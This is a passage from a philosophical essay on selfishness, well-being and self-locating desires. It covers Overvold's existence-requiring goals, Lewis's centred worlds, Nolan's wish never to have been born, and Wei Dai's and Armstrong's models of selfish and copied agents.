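The most obvious objection to Overvold's rule is that it excludes posthumous fame. A poet who wants people to read her in a hundred years seems to want something for herself just as much as a poet who wants readers now. If so, the rule defines self-interest too narrowly.

Fame raises a worse problem for the rule. People can be famous after they cease to exist, so "Ada is famous at t" doesn't logically require Ada to exist at t, even if she is in fact alive then. Read strictly, the rule therefore excludes the desire for fame altogether and admits only related desires, such as the desire to enjoy being famous.

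Reputation generally has the same problem. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, discusses Joel Feinberg's case of Judy, who spends thirty years building an institution, partly for the good of society and partly for her own glory. A month before she dies, the institution collapses and she is personally disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. It seems plausible that her life went worse because of it. But an institution can thrive without its founder, and she can have a good name after she dies, so neither of these passes the test. Epicurus's argument doesn't help Overvold here, because Judy was still alive when the institution collapsed and she was disgraced.

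We could loosen the rule by requiring only that the person exist at *some* time. Nobody can be famous in 2126 without ever having existed, so posthumous fame would now count. But much else would count too. In the earlier example, the stranger's recovery did not seem to make Parfit's life go better. Yet if Parfit wants "the stranger I once met" to recover, what he wants also requires that he existed at some time. Whether the loosened rule counted his desire would therefore depend on how he described the stranger.

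The original rule also admits some desires that don't seem self-interested. "That I act morally" describes something that can happen only while I exist. Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, noticed that if acting morally is one of a person's major interests, then doing so may never be contrary to that person's self-interest. He called the suggestion ingenious but a bit counterintuitive. The rule also brings back the original puzzle for some people. Suppose the father wanted above all to *be* a man who does everything he can for his sons. This desire passes the test, and if it is strong enough, his suicide is again in his self-interest.

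Brandt had defended the theory that Overvold attacked, but in 1982 he accepted Overvold's criticism and agreed that a person must have some desires whose satisfaction does not add to that person's welfare. By 1991 he found the existence requirement counterintuitive and had given up desire theories of well-being. He argued that we don't think an event worthwhile for someone who does not like it when it occurs, and that desire theories have no sensible account of what is good for people whose desires change. He now held that an event is good for a person because of the total gratification the person gets from it, provided that the gratification would survive full information. Ada gets no gratification from anything that happens on Saturday, so L and D are equally good for her on this view too.

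Hooker (1991), in *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy*, was more sympathetic. He called the objection about self-sacrifice devastating and the revised theory appealing, though he thought the theory needed some modification.

Lukas goes to the other extreme and counts every desire toward his well-being. He says he wants people in the 29th century to flourish, the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. Most philosophers think it absurd that satisfying any of these desires could make his life go better for him. Lukas accepts that it could, by an amount equal to the intensity of the desire.

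If Ada wants L with an intensity of 8, then on his theory L adds 8 to the value of her life and D subtracts 8. But if every desire counts towards self-interest, describing her as purely self-interested rules out none of the desires she might have.

### Self-sacrifice without the rule

Overvold introduced his rule so that desire theories could allow for self-sacrifice. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that desire theorists never needed the rule for this, because only one way of stating their theory makes self-sacrifice impossible.

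On the version that Overvold attacked, we show the father the whole lives open to him and ask which he prefers. The one he prefers, when he is fully informed, is the best for him. On Heathwood's version, we don't ask him. We look at all the desires he would have over the course of each life, and work out how far each life would satisfy them. The better life is the one with the greater balance of satisfaction over frustration. (By "satisfaction" Heathwood means that the thing desired happens, whatever anybody feels about it.)

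To illustrate with invented numbers, in the short life the father's desire about college comes true, which adds 60, and the frustrations of his last moments subtract 10, for a total of 50. In the long life, he fails to pay for college and occasionally feels guilty about it, which subtracts 80. But he gets over it and satisfies decades of other desires, which add 400, for a total of 320. The long life is much better for him. He still prefers the short one, because on the day he decides, he cares more about his sons than about the desires he will have later. So he knowingly chooses the life that is worse for him, even though the theory counts all his desires.

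Heathwood argues that someone can fully appreciate these totals and still prefer the life with the lower one, as people do whenever they put off going to the dentist. Putting off the dentist may be irrational, but not every such preference is. In one of his examples, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence and desires it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares whether they do. The life of decadence would satisfy far more of the desires she would go on to have, but she chooses toil because she is benevolent when she makes the choice.

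Heathwood also has a reason for his version that is unrelated to sacrifice. People's preferences about their whole lives change. If the value of the father's life depended on how he ranked it at a given time, the same life could be good overall relative to Monday and bad overall relative to Tuesday. Heathwood thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long a life was relative to Tuesday.

His reply works less well when the sacrifice lasts only an evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. Heathwood points out that even if she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, volunteering does not necessarily satisfy her desires better, so it can still be a sacrifice. At the disco she would have had other desires, such as to hear the next song or to go on dancing with her partner,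 and the evening would have satisfied those. If she would instead have formed few such desires and spent the whole night wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he argues, it is no longer clear that she gives anything up by volunteering.

That last step will not persuade people who think Alice could have been better off at the disco without wanting to be there. But Heathwood's answer to Overvold's own case seems right, and it removes the main reason for accepting the existence rule as a theory of self-interest. Heathwood's example of a sports fan who wants her team to win is a reason to reject that theory. We can still use the rule to sort goals. Even if posthumous fame would be good for one poet, another poet could want only things that she has to be alive for.

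### Deriving indifference

Let *h* be a world-history, and let *E(h)* be the part of it in which the agent exists, up to and including her death. Suppose that the agent's utility function *u* depends only on this part. That is, for some function *f*,

u(h) = f(E(h)).

The histories L and D are the same until Ada dies, so E(L) = E(D). Therefore

u(L) = f(E(L)) = f(E(D)) = u(D).

Ada is indifferent between L and D. Strictly speaking, the two histories already differ on Thursday, because she chooses L in one and D in the other. We can remove this difference by assuming that she does not care about the act of choosing. Or we can let a coin toss on Saturday decide between L and D, and ask which result she is hoping for on Thursday.

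E(h) includes everything that happens anywhere in the world during Ada's life, so the derivation does not assume that she cares only about her own experiences. She could care a great deal whether her brother is well on Thursday, in a city she will never visit again, and the result would still hold as long as she did not care whether he is well on Saturday.

Uncertainty makes no difference either. Suppose one act gives a 90 per cent chance of L and another gives 10 per cent, but both give Ada the same chances of every course her own life might take. The two acts then have the same expected utility, so she is indifferent between them.

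Even if Ada hasn't settled how to weigh her goals, she is indifferent between L and D rather than lacking a ranking of them. We would need a set of utility functions to represent her, and these might differ on whether a day of comfort is worth more than an hour of triumph. But if each function depends only on E(h), each assigns L and D the same value.

If all Ada's goals are existence-requiring, that is almost enough to make her utility depend only on E(h). No such goal can be fulfilled after Friday, under L or under D, and everything before Friday is the same in both. But suppose Ada wants to be, on Thursday, the subject of a portrait that will hang for five hundred years. This goal is existence-requiring, because she can be the subject of such a portrait on Thursday only if she exists on Thursday. Yet if someone burns the portrait on Saturday, she never was the subject of such a portrait.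 To derive indifference, we must also require that whether a goal is fulfilled at a time does not depend on what happens later. Without this requirement, an agent can have a stake in the future even though each of her goals concerns only a time when she is alive.

An agent who is indifferent to everything after her death can still care when she dies. If Ada dies a week later, E(h) is longer, and *f* can give it a different number. Suppose *f* adds up her pleasure, at 10 units a day. The days from Thursday onwards are worth 20 if she dies at the end of Friday and 90 if she dies a week later, so she prefers the later death. She would prefer it even if it came with D and the earlier death came with L. If each day brought her 5 units of pain instead, the totals would be −10 and −45, and she would prefer to die on Friday.

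None of this follows if Ada has self-relational goals. Let *r(h)* measure how well things go, at any time, for whatever she cares about because it is related to her, and let *w* be the weight she gives it:

u(h) = f(E(h)) + w·r(h).

The part of the history in which she exists is still the same under L and D, so its value cancels when we subtract:

u(L) − u(D) = w·(r(L) − r(D)).

If r(L) is 10 and r(D) is 0, Ada prefers L for any positive weight on her self-relational goal, even one in a million, because nothing in her life depends on whether she gets L or D. Overvold's father needed a much greater weight because he had decades of his own life to lose.

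A self-referential goal may not lead Ada to prefer L. If all she wants is for her portrait to go on hanging in the town hall, it can hang there just as well in D, where everybody is dead, so she is indifferent. If she wants people to admire it, she prefers L, though not out of concern for the admirers. If she is ashamed of her life and wants no one to remember it, she prefers D.

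## Indexical preferences and worlds without the agent

All Ada's goals mention Ada, but a goal that mentions her by name is different from one that mentions her as "I". Suppose Dora and Edith wake up in hospital with amnesia. A nurse tells them both that Edith will recover easily and that Dora needs hours of painful surgery. Each woman hopes that she is not Dora. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, uses a similar case to show that such hopes do not identify a person by name. Dora hopes that *she* is somebody else, rather than hoping, absurdly, that Dora is not Dora.

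Ada's hope is indexical, meaning that its content depends on who "I" refers to or when "now" is, as well as on how the world is. A selfish agent will have many such preferences. But if Ada's preferences depend on her place in a world, it is hard to see how they could rank worlds in which she has no place.

### Two gods with nothing left to learn

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know which possible world they live in and every fact about it. ("De dicto" attitudes are about how the world is, and "de se" attitudes are about oneself.) One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which god he is, perhaps because they see every part of the world equally well and so can't tell where they are looking from.

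The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) breaks the argument into steps:

1. Each god is ignorant of something.
2. Each god already believes every true proposition about how the world is, and it isn't ignorance to lack the false ones.
3. So what each god lacks is not belief in any proposition about how the world is.

Some philosophers think two worlds could be exactly alike except that the gods have swapped places. They might say each god doesn't know which of these two worlds is his. Lewis replied that even if we told a god which world was his, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he was standing on.

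The same thing happens with desires. Suppose the gods find their world very good and want to live in exactly that world. They then have a preference about every fact there is. But neither god much cares which of the two he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more without wanting the world to be any different.

Lewis concluded that we always desire properties, meaning things we want to be true of ourselves. People who want to be healthy want the property of being healthy. On this view, people who want malaria to end want the property of living in a world where malaria ends.

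Another way to represent these contents goes back to W. V. Quine, who wrote about a cat running from a dog. The cat wants to be on the roof. Some possible worlds contain two very similar cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. Does our cat want one of those worlds or fear it? We can't answer until we mark one of the cats as the one it would be. Quine did this by marking a point in space and time, which for a cat was the centre of gravity of its pineal gland. A centred world, as the term is used here, is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time:

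c = (w, i, t)

A property then corresponds to a set of centred worlds. Being on a roof, for example, corresponds to the set of centred worlds in which *i* is on a roof at *t*.

The time has to be included because people also care about when "now" is. While Lewis was reading applications for graduate admissions, he knew that he would finish by Wednesday evening, sit down by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over". Since he already knew the timetable, he would be pleased on Wednesday because he was now at the later end of it, not because he had learned anything new about it.

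Decision theory needs little change to handle indexical preferences. Lewis borrowed the philosopher John Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a lower floor of the Widener Library, where the way out is up. He has also read that an amnesiac is lost in each place. In a world where both go down, one escapes and the other doesn't, so Lingens can't say how much he wants that world until he knows which of them he is. Utilities must therefore be assigned to centred worlds, but expected utility is calculated as before. If he thinks it 70 per cent likely that he is the one at Stanford, and he values getting out at 1 and staying lost at 0, going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has 0.3.

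### The crusader and the snob

Oddly, this account makes every goal, even an apparently unselfish one, a goal about the agent, at least in form. The machine that wants as many paperclips as possible now wants the property of living in a world with as many paperclips as possible. Lewis noticed this consequence and happily accepted it. He compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town, since both want to live somewhere nice.

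The form of a desire doesn't settle whether it is self-centred, because if it did, Ada would be no more self-centred than anyone else. But the machine and the snob still differ. Everyone in a world full of paperclips lives in such a world, while only some inhabitants of a world live in the better part of town. We can therefore ask whether an agent ever ranks two centres in the same world differently. The snob and Lingens do, but the machine doesn't, because the number of paperclips in a world is the same for every centre in it.

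This is a reasonable test for indexical preferences, but it compares only places that somebody occupies. The difference Nolan cares about appears in worlds that never contain the agent.

### Moving the centre from Thursday to Saturday

Ada chooses on Thursday, so the two centred worlds that matter to her are

(L, Ada, Thursday) and (D, Ada, Thursday).

In the first, she has the property of being followed by people who live well, and in the second, by people who die. She already has one of these properties on Thursday, although the events that give it to her happen on Saturday. The two centred worlds are different, so a utility function can give them different numbers. Nolan, a critic of this way of representing desires, agrees that it works in this case. Even the desire to be gone from some date onwards is easy to represent as the set of possible individuals who do not exist after that date.

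If the centre is moved to Saturday, there is no centred world (L, Ada, Saturday), because Ada does not exist then. A utility function defined on centred worlds therefore gives no number. Ada can still have preferences about Saturday, because she holds them on Thursday and the centre should be placed there.

Lewis's treatment of time makes this mistake easier to see. He took the subject of a desire to be a momentary slice of a person. An insomniac may know that he will lie awake all night, yet his slice at 3:49 a.m. can still wonder what time it is. On this view, Thursday's slice of Ada exists on neither Friday nor Saturday. If she wants to have soup on Friday, she wants the property of being followed by a later slice of Ada who has soup. If not existing at the later time prevented her from caring about it, she could not want the soup either.

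Some preferences concern only the time at which the agent has them. If Ada cared only about how she feels *now*, then on Thursday she would not care what happens on Saturday. But she would not care about Friday's pain either, which is a much stranger attitude than ordinary selfishness and has nothing to do with her dying.

So centred worlds make it possible for Ada to prefer L, but they don't imply that she does. Being followed by L is a rather thin property, like the change in Confucius, in Parfit's example, when another man cuts his own cheek shaving. If Ada wants only pleasure, she won't care whether L follows her.

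### Worlds in which Ada was never born

Let L₀ and D₀ be two further world-histories, in which Ada never exists. In L₀ the people alive on Saturday live well, and in D₀ they die. This time we cannot move the centre to an earlier day in Ada's life.

These worlds have other centres, such as (L₀, Ada's brother, Thursday). Ada may have views about them, but those views concern how much she would like to *be* her brother, so we can't infer from them how she ranks L₀, where he exists and she does not.

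Most people seem to rank worlds in which they do not exist without difficulty. Nolan imagines a world in which kidnappers separate his parents and torture them to death six months before his conception. In another world, his parents stay together and are happy, but cannot have children. He does not exist in either world, and he much prefers the second. Many people also prefer that the Axis powers lose the Second World War, even if they would then never have been born.

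Lewis's account turns wanting the Axis to lose into wanting to live in a world where the Axis loses. Nolan calls the corresponding attitude to suffering "cosmic squeamishness", the desire not to be in the same world as avoidable misery rather than the desire that there be none. He accepts that some people may be like this. Someone who is glad the Axis lost only because he would not otherwise have been born has a desire about himself, but someone who is glad because he hates dictatorship presumably has a different desire.

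The table shows how five possible Adas, each with a single desire, rank the four histories. The numbers are invented and comparable only within a row.

| What Ada wants | L | D | L₀ | D₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That people live well | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To have lived in a world where people go on living well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not to have lived in a world where everyone dies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pleasure for herself | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
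| Never to have existed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The zeros for the pleasure-seeker assume that she counts having no life as equal to having a life without pleasure. She need not.)

The first three Adas all choose L on Thursday, but only the first cares about L for the sake of the people in it. The second and third have purely self-referential goals. They save everyone who outlives them because of what doing so would make true of themselves, yet they are indifferent between L₀ and D₀.

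Nolan suggests that we could perhaps paraphrase the desire to live in a world where the Axis loses as the desire that, if I exist, the Axis loses. The table shows that these desires differ when the agent never exists. The second Ada wants to be in a good world, so never having lived is as bad for her as D. The third wants only to avoid being in a bad world, which she does if she never lives, so for her L₀ and D₀ are as good as L.

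On the most straightforward reading of Lewis, a desire comes true in a world only if the person who has it has the desired property there. Ada has no properties in L₀ or D₀, so none of her desires come true in those worlds. The first row of the table becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, and we can no longer distinguish the humanitarian from the second Ada. The last row becomes all zeros, as though nothing could satisfy the wish never to have existed.

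### Wishing never to have been born

Nolan describes a man, Sadsack, who wants more than anything never to have existed, not just to stop existing now. His wish is about himself, but it is the opposite of an existence-requiring goal because it can come true only if he never exists. No set of possible individuals can represent this wish, because every possible individual exists in its own world. Using a set of impossible individuals instead would treat the wish as impossible to fulfill, which is wrong because many possible worlds do not contain Sadsack.

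It is easy to confuse the wish never to have been born with the wish to die. Someone who finds every minute of life bad would prefer a life of one minute to a life of two, and would like to die as soon as possible. Some people think a selfish wish never to have been born could amount to no more than this. They say that being born is not something that happens to anybody, because things can start happening to you only after you are born.

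This may be right about harm, but it isn't right about preference. An Ada who loses one unit of utility for each minute of life scores −1 for one minute and −2 for two. Her dislike of long lives doesn't commit her to extending the series and giving 0 to never being born. She might have no view about that. Conversely, the Ada in the last row of the table gains nothing by dying early, because her one wish failed when she was born and stays failed however long she lives. Nolan thinks Sadsack may need some other preferences to be intelligible as an agent, such as preferring to stop existing quickly, given that he exists.

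A sceptic could ask what would show that anyone wishes never to have existed. Nobody who has this wish can have it come true, and Lewis thought of desires as states that help to cause behaviour. He once remarked of another impossible desire that it was so far removed from conduct that he couldn't tell whether he had it. Nolan replies that people with this wish might say so, resent their parents, or regret their own existence. They might also pay a fraud who claimed to have a time machine that could erase them from the past. He adds a story about a philosopher who was glad that only the present exists, because it meant that one day he would not exist in any sense.

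These examples make it fairly plausible that the wish exists. They don't show that it is rational, and Nolan doesn't claim that they do.

### Does it matter for choices?

A defender of Lewis can reply that we never have to choose between L₀ and D₀. As Nolan puts it on his opponent's behalf, "That choice was made for us already." When Ada deliberates, she knows that she exists, so every outcome open to her contains her at some time, even if she soon stops existing.

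A similar thought appears in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, where the desirability of a proposition A is an average of the utilities of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true:

Des(A) = p(w₁ given A)·u(w₁) + p(w₂ given A)·u(w₂) + …

We normally calculate p(w given A) by dividing by the probability of A. Ada is certain that she exists, so "Ada never exists" has probability zero, and its desirability is undefined. The individual worlds still have utilities, and only the probabilities used to weight them are undefined. Nolan points out that we can define these weights by allowing conditional probabilities even where the condition has probability zero.

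Nolan grants that Lewis's model works for many practical purposes, but he gives some reasons for going further. We want to understand our minds as well as predict choices, and we care whether the humanitarian is really like the snob. The difference might also help us predict what people do. Nolan has a hunch that someone who wants not to share a world with poverty is more likely to accept the chance never to meet anyone poor again than someone who wants there to be no poverty. A confused person may also believe that she can choose to be erased from history. If a humanitarian hallucinates that God will reward her erasure with universal happiness, she may accept, though she would refuse if the reward were an Axis victory.

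The defender of Lewis is right about Ada's choice. Her preference between L and D doesn't depend on anything in the last two columns of the table. But we can learn from those columns why she prefers L, which we can't learn from her choice on Thursday.

### Turner's two ways of having a property

In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner (2009) tries to keep properties as the objects of desire while allowing Sadsack's wish to come true in worlds where Sadsack doesn't exist. Turner traces the problem to two assumptions. One is that a desire comes true in a world only if the person who has it has the desired property there. The other is that a thing can have properties in a world only if it exists there.

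One could reject the second assumption. According to a view Turner associates with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, everything exists necessarily, and what we ordinarily call not existing is just not being concrete. On this view, Sadsack wants not to be concrete, and there are worlds in which he isn't. Turner prefers a solution that doesn't depend on such a contested view, so he revises the first assumption instead.

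He borrows Kit Fine's distinction between two ways for a proposition to be true of a world. A proposition is true *in* a world if it exists there and is true there. It is true *at* a world if it correctly describes that world from outside, whether or not it exists there. Suppose that the proposition "Leibniz does not exist" has Leibniz himself as a part, and so exists only in worlds where Leibniz does. Then it is never true in a world without Leibniz, because it doesn't exist there, but it is true at such a world, because it describes that world correctly.

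Turner extends this distinction to properties. Think of a property as a sentence with a gap in it, such as "x does not exist". Put Sadsack into the gap and we get the proposition that Sadsack does not exist, which is true at every world without him. So Sadsack has the property of not existing *at* those worlds, even though he has no properties *in* them. More generally, if F(x) is the proposition we get by putting x into the gap, then

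x has F at w if and only if F(x) is true at w.

A desire comes true at a world if the person has the desired property *at* that world. This also deals with ordinary selfless desires. "There is world peace" doesn't refer to the person who wants it, so it gives the same proposition whoever wants it, and that proposition is true at some worlds where the person never exists. In the table, the first row goes back to 1, 0, 1, 0, and the last row to 0, 0, 1, 1.

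An opponent may say that this is cheating. If non-existence is a property, it must be a way for something to *be*, and nothing can be any way at a world where it doesn't exist. "Sadsack is non-existent" would then be false at every world, even at worlds without him, where "it is not the case that Sadsack exists" would be true. Turner doesn't know what to make of this distinction, but he grants it. He takes the object of desire to be the function from a person to a proposition, and stops insisting that this function is a property. He admits that this may be a retreat, but he thinks it leaves him in a stronger position.

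The retreat changes more than the terminology. Lewis took a property to be the set of its possible bearers. On that definition, not existing and being a round square are the same property, since both sets are empty, so wanting one would be wanting the other. Turner's functions distinguish the two, but they are not sets of possible individuals. In the terms used above, they amount to sets of centred worlds in which the marked individual may not exist. Anyone who adopts them has to give up the simple picture of desire as a wish to occupy some position among the possibilities.

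Someone who keeps that picture has to say that humanitarians are squeamish, and that Sadsack wants either something impossible or something other than what he seems to want. Nolan thinks Lewis might have accepted this. Lewis believed that all possible worlds are equally real and that the actual world is just the one we are in. On that view, it is hard to see what a desire about the facts could be except a desire about one's own location.

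Nolan gives up the unified theory instead. He must then explain how desires about oneself fit together with desires about the world, and he says he has no quick explanation. Adding ordinary propositions for the selfless desires wouldn't be enough, because Sadsack's wish is about himself but still concerns worlds without him. Turner's functions handle that case too, so his solution is more attractive, at least to those not particularly attached to Lewis's definition of a property.

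### Putting the chooser into the choice

Ferrante (2008), in *“Chooser dependant” preferences, and attitudes de se*, applies Lewis's theory to a puzzle from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't take it herself. Sen suggested that her preferences depend on who is choosing. Ferrante would rather give the guest a single set of preferences and treat who chooses as part of what she prefers. She wants to be someone who sits in the chair because the host led her there, rather than someone who grabbed it.

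Ada could have a preference like this. She might hate to be the person who chose D but not mind if D came about by a coin toss. She would then choose L on Thursday, but she wouldn't hope for either result if a coin decided.

Ferrante also considers worlds that do not include the chooser. He calls attitudes towards them "disinterested", because nothing in those worlds affects the chooser and the chooser can do nothing in them. He adds that one might argue the chooser has no reason to have such attitudes at all. He distinguishes them from "impartial" attitudes, which concern worlds the chooser does live in but do not depend on which position the chooser occupies there.

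L and D both contain Ada, so even if Ferrante's suggestion is right, it applies to L₀ and D₀, not to her choice. Even there, it relies on the idea that we have reason to care only about what we can affect or what affects us. Nolan's parents are a good counterexample. He can do nothing for them in a world he never enters, but it would be strange to say he therefore has no reason to prefer that nobody tortures them there.

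In an online argument about people who never come into existence, one side held that a preference vanishes along with the person who has it. On this view, a preference is part of a person, like a leg, so without the person there is only a preference that the person would have had. The other side replied that a preference is a ranking, which we can consult whether or not anyone exists to hold it, just as we can work out whether a bridge would bear the weight of somebody who doesn't exist. Which way a hypothetical vote would go is a separate question from whether to count it.

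The reply is correct about Ada on Saturday. She no longer prefers anything, but her executor can consult the ranking she had on Thursday and see whether L was above D. The reply helps less with an Ada who never exists. One possible Ada wants people to live well and another wants only pleasure, so there is no single ranking to consult until we say which one we mean.

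## How a selfish agent picks out itself

A world-history contains many people, and none of them is labelled "me". Anyone building a selfish agent would therefore have to decide how its utility function picks out the agent. The answer should also cover cases where it is unclear who the agent is, such as after someone has copied it. This matters for Ada's puzzle, which assumes that we can tell when she no longer exists.

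Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, described three ways to design a selfish agent. He didn't think that anyone should build one. He thought that human values are at least partly selfish, and that ideas from the design of artificial agents might help to explain how. The designs are:

- A utility function over world-histories that never changes and contains a detailed description of the agent.
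- A utility function over world-histories that changes as the agent observes things. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.
- A utility function that depends only on what the agent perceives.

### A built-in description

Suppose Ada's utility function contains a description that fits only one woman. As before, whether Ada prefers L depends on whether the function counts that woman's pleasures or, say, her posthumous admirers. The description determines whom Ada's goals are about, but not whether they cover anything that happens after Friday.

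Ada would want to keep this function, because a later Ada with the same function will pursue exactly what the present Ada wants. Changing it could only hinder that. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Suppose a machine makes a perfect duplicate of Ada, and the duplicate wakes up in the next room. She has the same function as Ada, containing the same description. If the description fits only the original body, the duplicate will care only about Ada and put Ada's interests before her own. If it describes a personality that the two women share, each will care about both of them equally. Each of two copies of an ordinary selfish person, however, would presumably put herself first.

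One commenter objected that an agent like this isn't selfish in any special sense, because caring about the welfare of one particular individual is an ordinary preference about the world that somebody else could also have. Ada's executor, for instance, could have a utility function that includes a description of Ada. Wei Dai replied that by "selfish" he meant caring about a particular individual *who happens to be oneself*.

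The commenter seems to be right about this design. Ada is selfish and her executor is devoted only because the description fits Ada, and this fact is not part of the function. So it is no harder to see how Ada could rank histories that continue after her death than how her executor could.

Wei Dai worried instead that people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The commenter answered that a brain needs only a way to point to itself. A computer can store a file's location as a position on its own disk. If you copy that position to another computer, it refers to different data, but if you carry the whole computer next door, the position still refers to the same data. In the same way, "the person whose brain this is" picks out Ada when it is in Ada's brain.

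This is a more plausible account of people, but it makes copying harder for Ada to accept. In the duplicate's brain, the pointer picks out the duplicate, so each woman puts herself first. If Ada cares before the copying how both of them will fare, she may wish that neither of them would put herself first.

### Concern that narrows

Under the design that learns from observation, Ada begins by caring about everyone. When she sees that she lives by the sea, she stops caring about people who have never seen it. Further observations, such as a particular scar on her left hand, narrow the group until nobody else has seen everything she has, and she cares only about herself. On Thursday she is indifferent between L and D because she fares equally well in both. Before her first observation, she would have preferred L for everybody's sake.

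The early Ada can foresee that by Thursday she will be ready to let everyone who would outlive her die in exchange for a slightly better supper, so she has a reason to stop her values from changing. She has such a reason at every later stage too, since any further narrowing will make her neglect somebody she still cares about.

Wei Dai thought that an artificial agent of this kind would replace its utility function with a fixed copy of its current values. A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and try to reverse the changes. But if she reversed all of them, she would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai did not know whether we should freeze our selfish values, reverse them, or leave them as they are. Ada would be indifferent between L and D if she froze her values on Thursday, but she would prefer L if she reversed all the changes.

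When an agent of this kind is copied, each duplicate wakes up caring about both, because they have made all the same observations. If one then sees a blue wall and the other a green one, each stops caring about the other.

Counterfactual mugging, a well-known problem, creates the same conflict without any copying. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Ada for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth ½·$10,000 − ½·$100 = $4,950 to her, and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. But once she has seen tails, she no longer cares about the possible Ada who sees heads, so she keeps her $100. Before the toss, she would therefore want to turn herself into someone who pays.

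### Nothing but perceptions

Wei Dai thought an agent with an experience-based utility function would also refuse to pay. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it receives. An agent like this needs no description of itself, because only its own perceptions affect its utility. One commenter thought human selfishness was no mystery for the same reason. We feel only our own pleasures and pains, so it would be more surprising if we cared about pains we can't feel.

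Another commenter doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, and asked if there were other objections to this design. Wei Dai offered a simpler case. Suppose someone is about to copy Ada, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If Ada thinks she has an even chance of becoming either copy, she hopes the chooser will be generous, since her expected pleasure is ½·2 = 1 unit if the chooser is generous and only ½·1 = ½ if the chooser is selfish. But the chooser will feel only her own pleasure, so the chooser will take the 1 unit. Ada would therefore want to become a different kind of agent before the copying.

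This objection is easier to accept than the one about the predictor, but it depends on Ada already having a view about how to value two future streams of perceptions. A utility function that takes a single stream as input doesn't give her that view. Perhaps the case shows that her utility function is incomplete, rather than that she would reject it.

Applied to a whole life, an experience-based function still leaves Ada indifferent between L and D.

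### Selfish copies and a bet

A disagreement about a bet shows how much can depend on whom a selfish agent counts as herself. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) is about how agents should choose when they can't tell which of several copies they are. In one version of the problem, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one woman, and on tails it creates two identical women in separate, identical rooms. Each woman can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she be willing to pay?

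Armstrong's selfish woman doesn't care about any other version of herself. Two such women can state their goal in the same words, "everything to me!", and still want different things, just as nationalists in two countries can both believe in "my country right or wrong". But he assumes that even a selfish agent values a sufficiently close *future* version of herself, since otherwise she would hardly be an agent. Closeness can be judged in more than one way.

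Call the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about Beauty, so it makes no difference to her what happens if Snow White is the only woman. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she values whoever exists on heads, because that woman has exactly the same mind. For a coupon that costs *x* pounds, the expected utilities of buying are

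physical: ¼·(−x) + ¼·0 + ½·(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

psychological: ¼·(−x) + ¼·(−x) + ½·(1 − x) = ½ − x.

The physically selfish woman will therefore pay up to about 67p, and the psychologically selfish woman only up to 50p.

Armstrong originally gave 50p as the answer for all selfish agents. Beluga argued for the higher price in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, using a thought experiment in which each room already contains a gnome who will adopt the goals of any woman who appears there. The gnome doesn't know which room he is in or how the coin will land, so there are four equally likely cases. A woman appears in his room in three of them, and the coin lands tails in two of those three. Once he sees her, he should assign tails a probability of ⅔ and advise her to pay up to two-thirds of the prize. A selfish woman seems to have no good reason to ignore this advice.

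In the comments, Beluga also argued the other side. The woman who would have been in the room if the coin had landed differently shares no past with the woman who is there, so a selfish woman may not regard the other as herself, and might then refuse to pay more than half. Beluga wondered whether our everyday notion of selfishness is too imprecise to settle the matter.

Another commenter treated selfishness as indifference between all worlds in which the agent doesn't exist, and warned that the constant utility we assign to them matters if the agent can affect whether she exists.

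The 2017 version of Armstrong's paper gives both prices. In his notes, he says selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. He would also rather infer an agent's identity from her preferences than the other way round. This may work for copies, but without some limit it would imply that the father in Overvold's example, who died to pay for his sons' education, is the same person as his sons.

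### When Ada no longer exists

In Ada's case, we assumed that she will not exist on Saturday. Now suppose a clinic scans her brain on Thursday, before she makes her choice, and on Saturday builds a woman with her memories, character and plans. Would Ada then exist on Saturday?

If being Ada means having a particular living body, Ada died on Friday, when that body died. The woman from the clinic is somebody else who remembers Ada's life. If Ada cares only about the body that died, she has no selfish interest in whether the new woman thrives.

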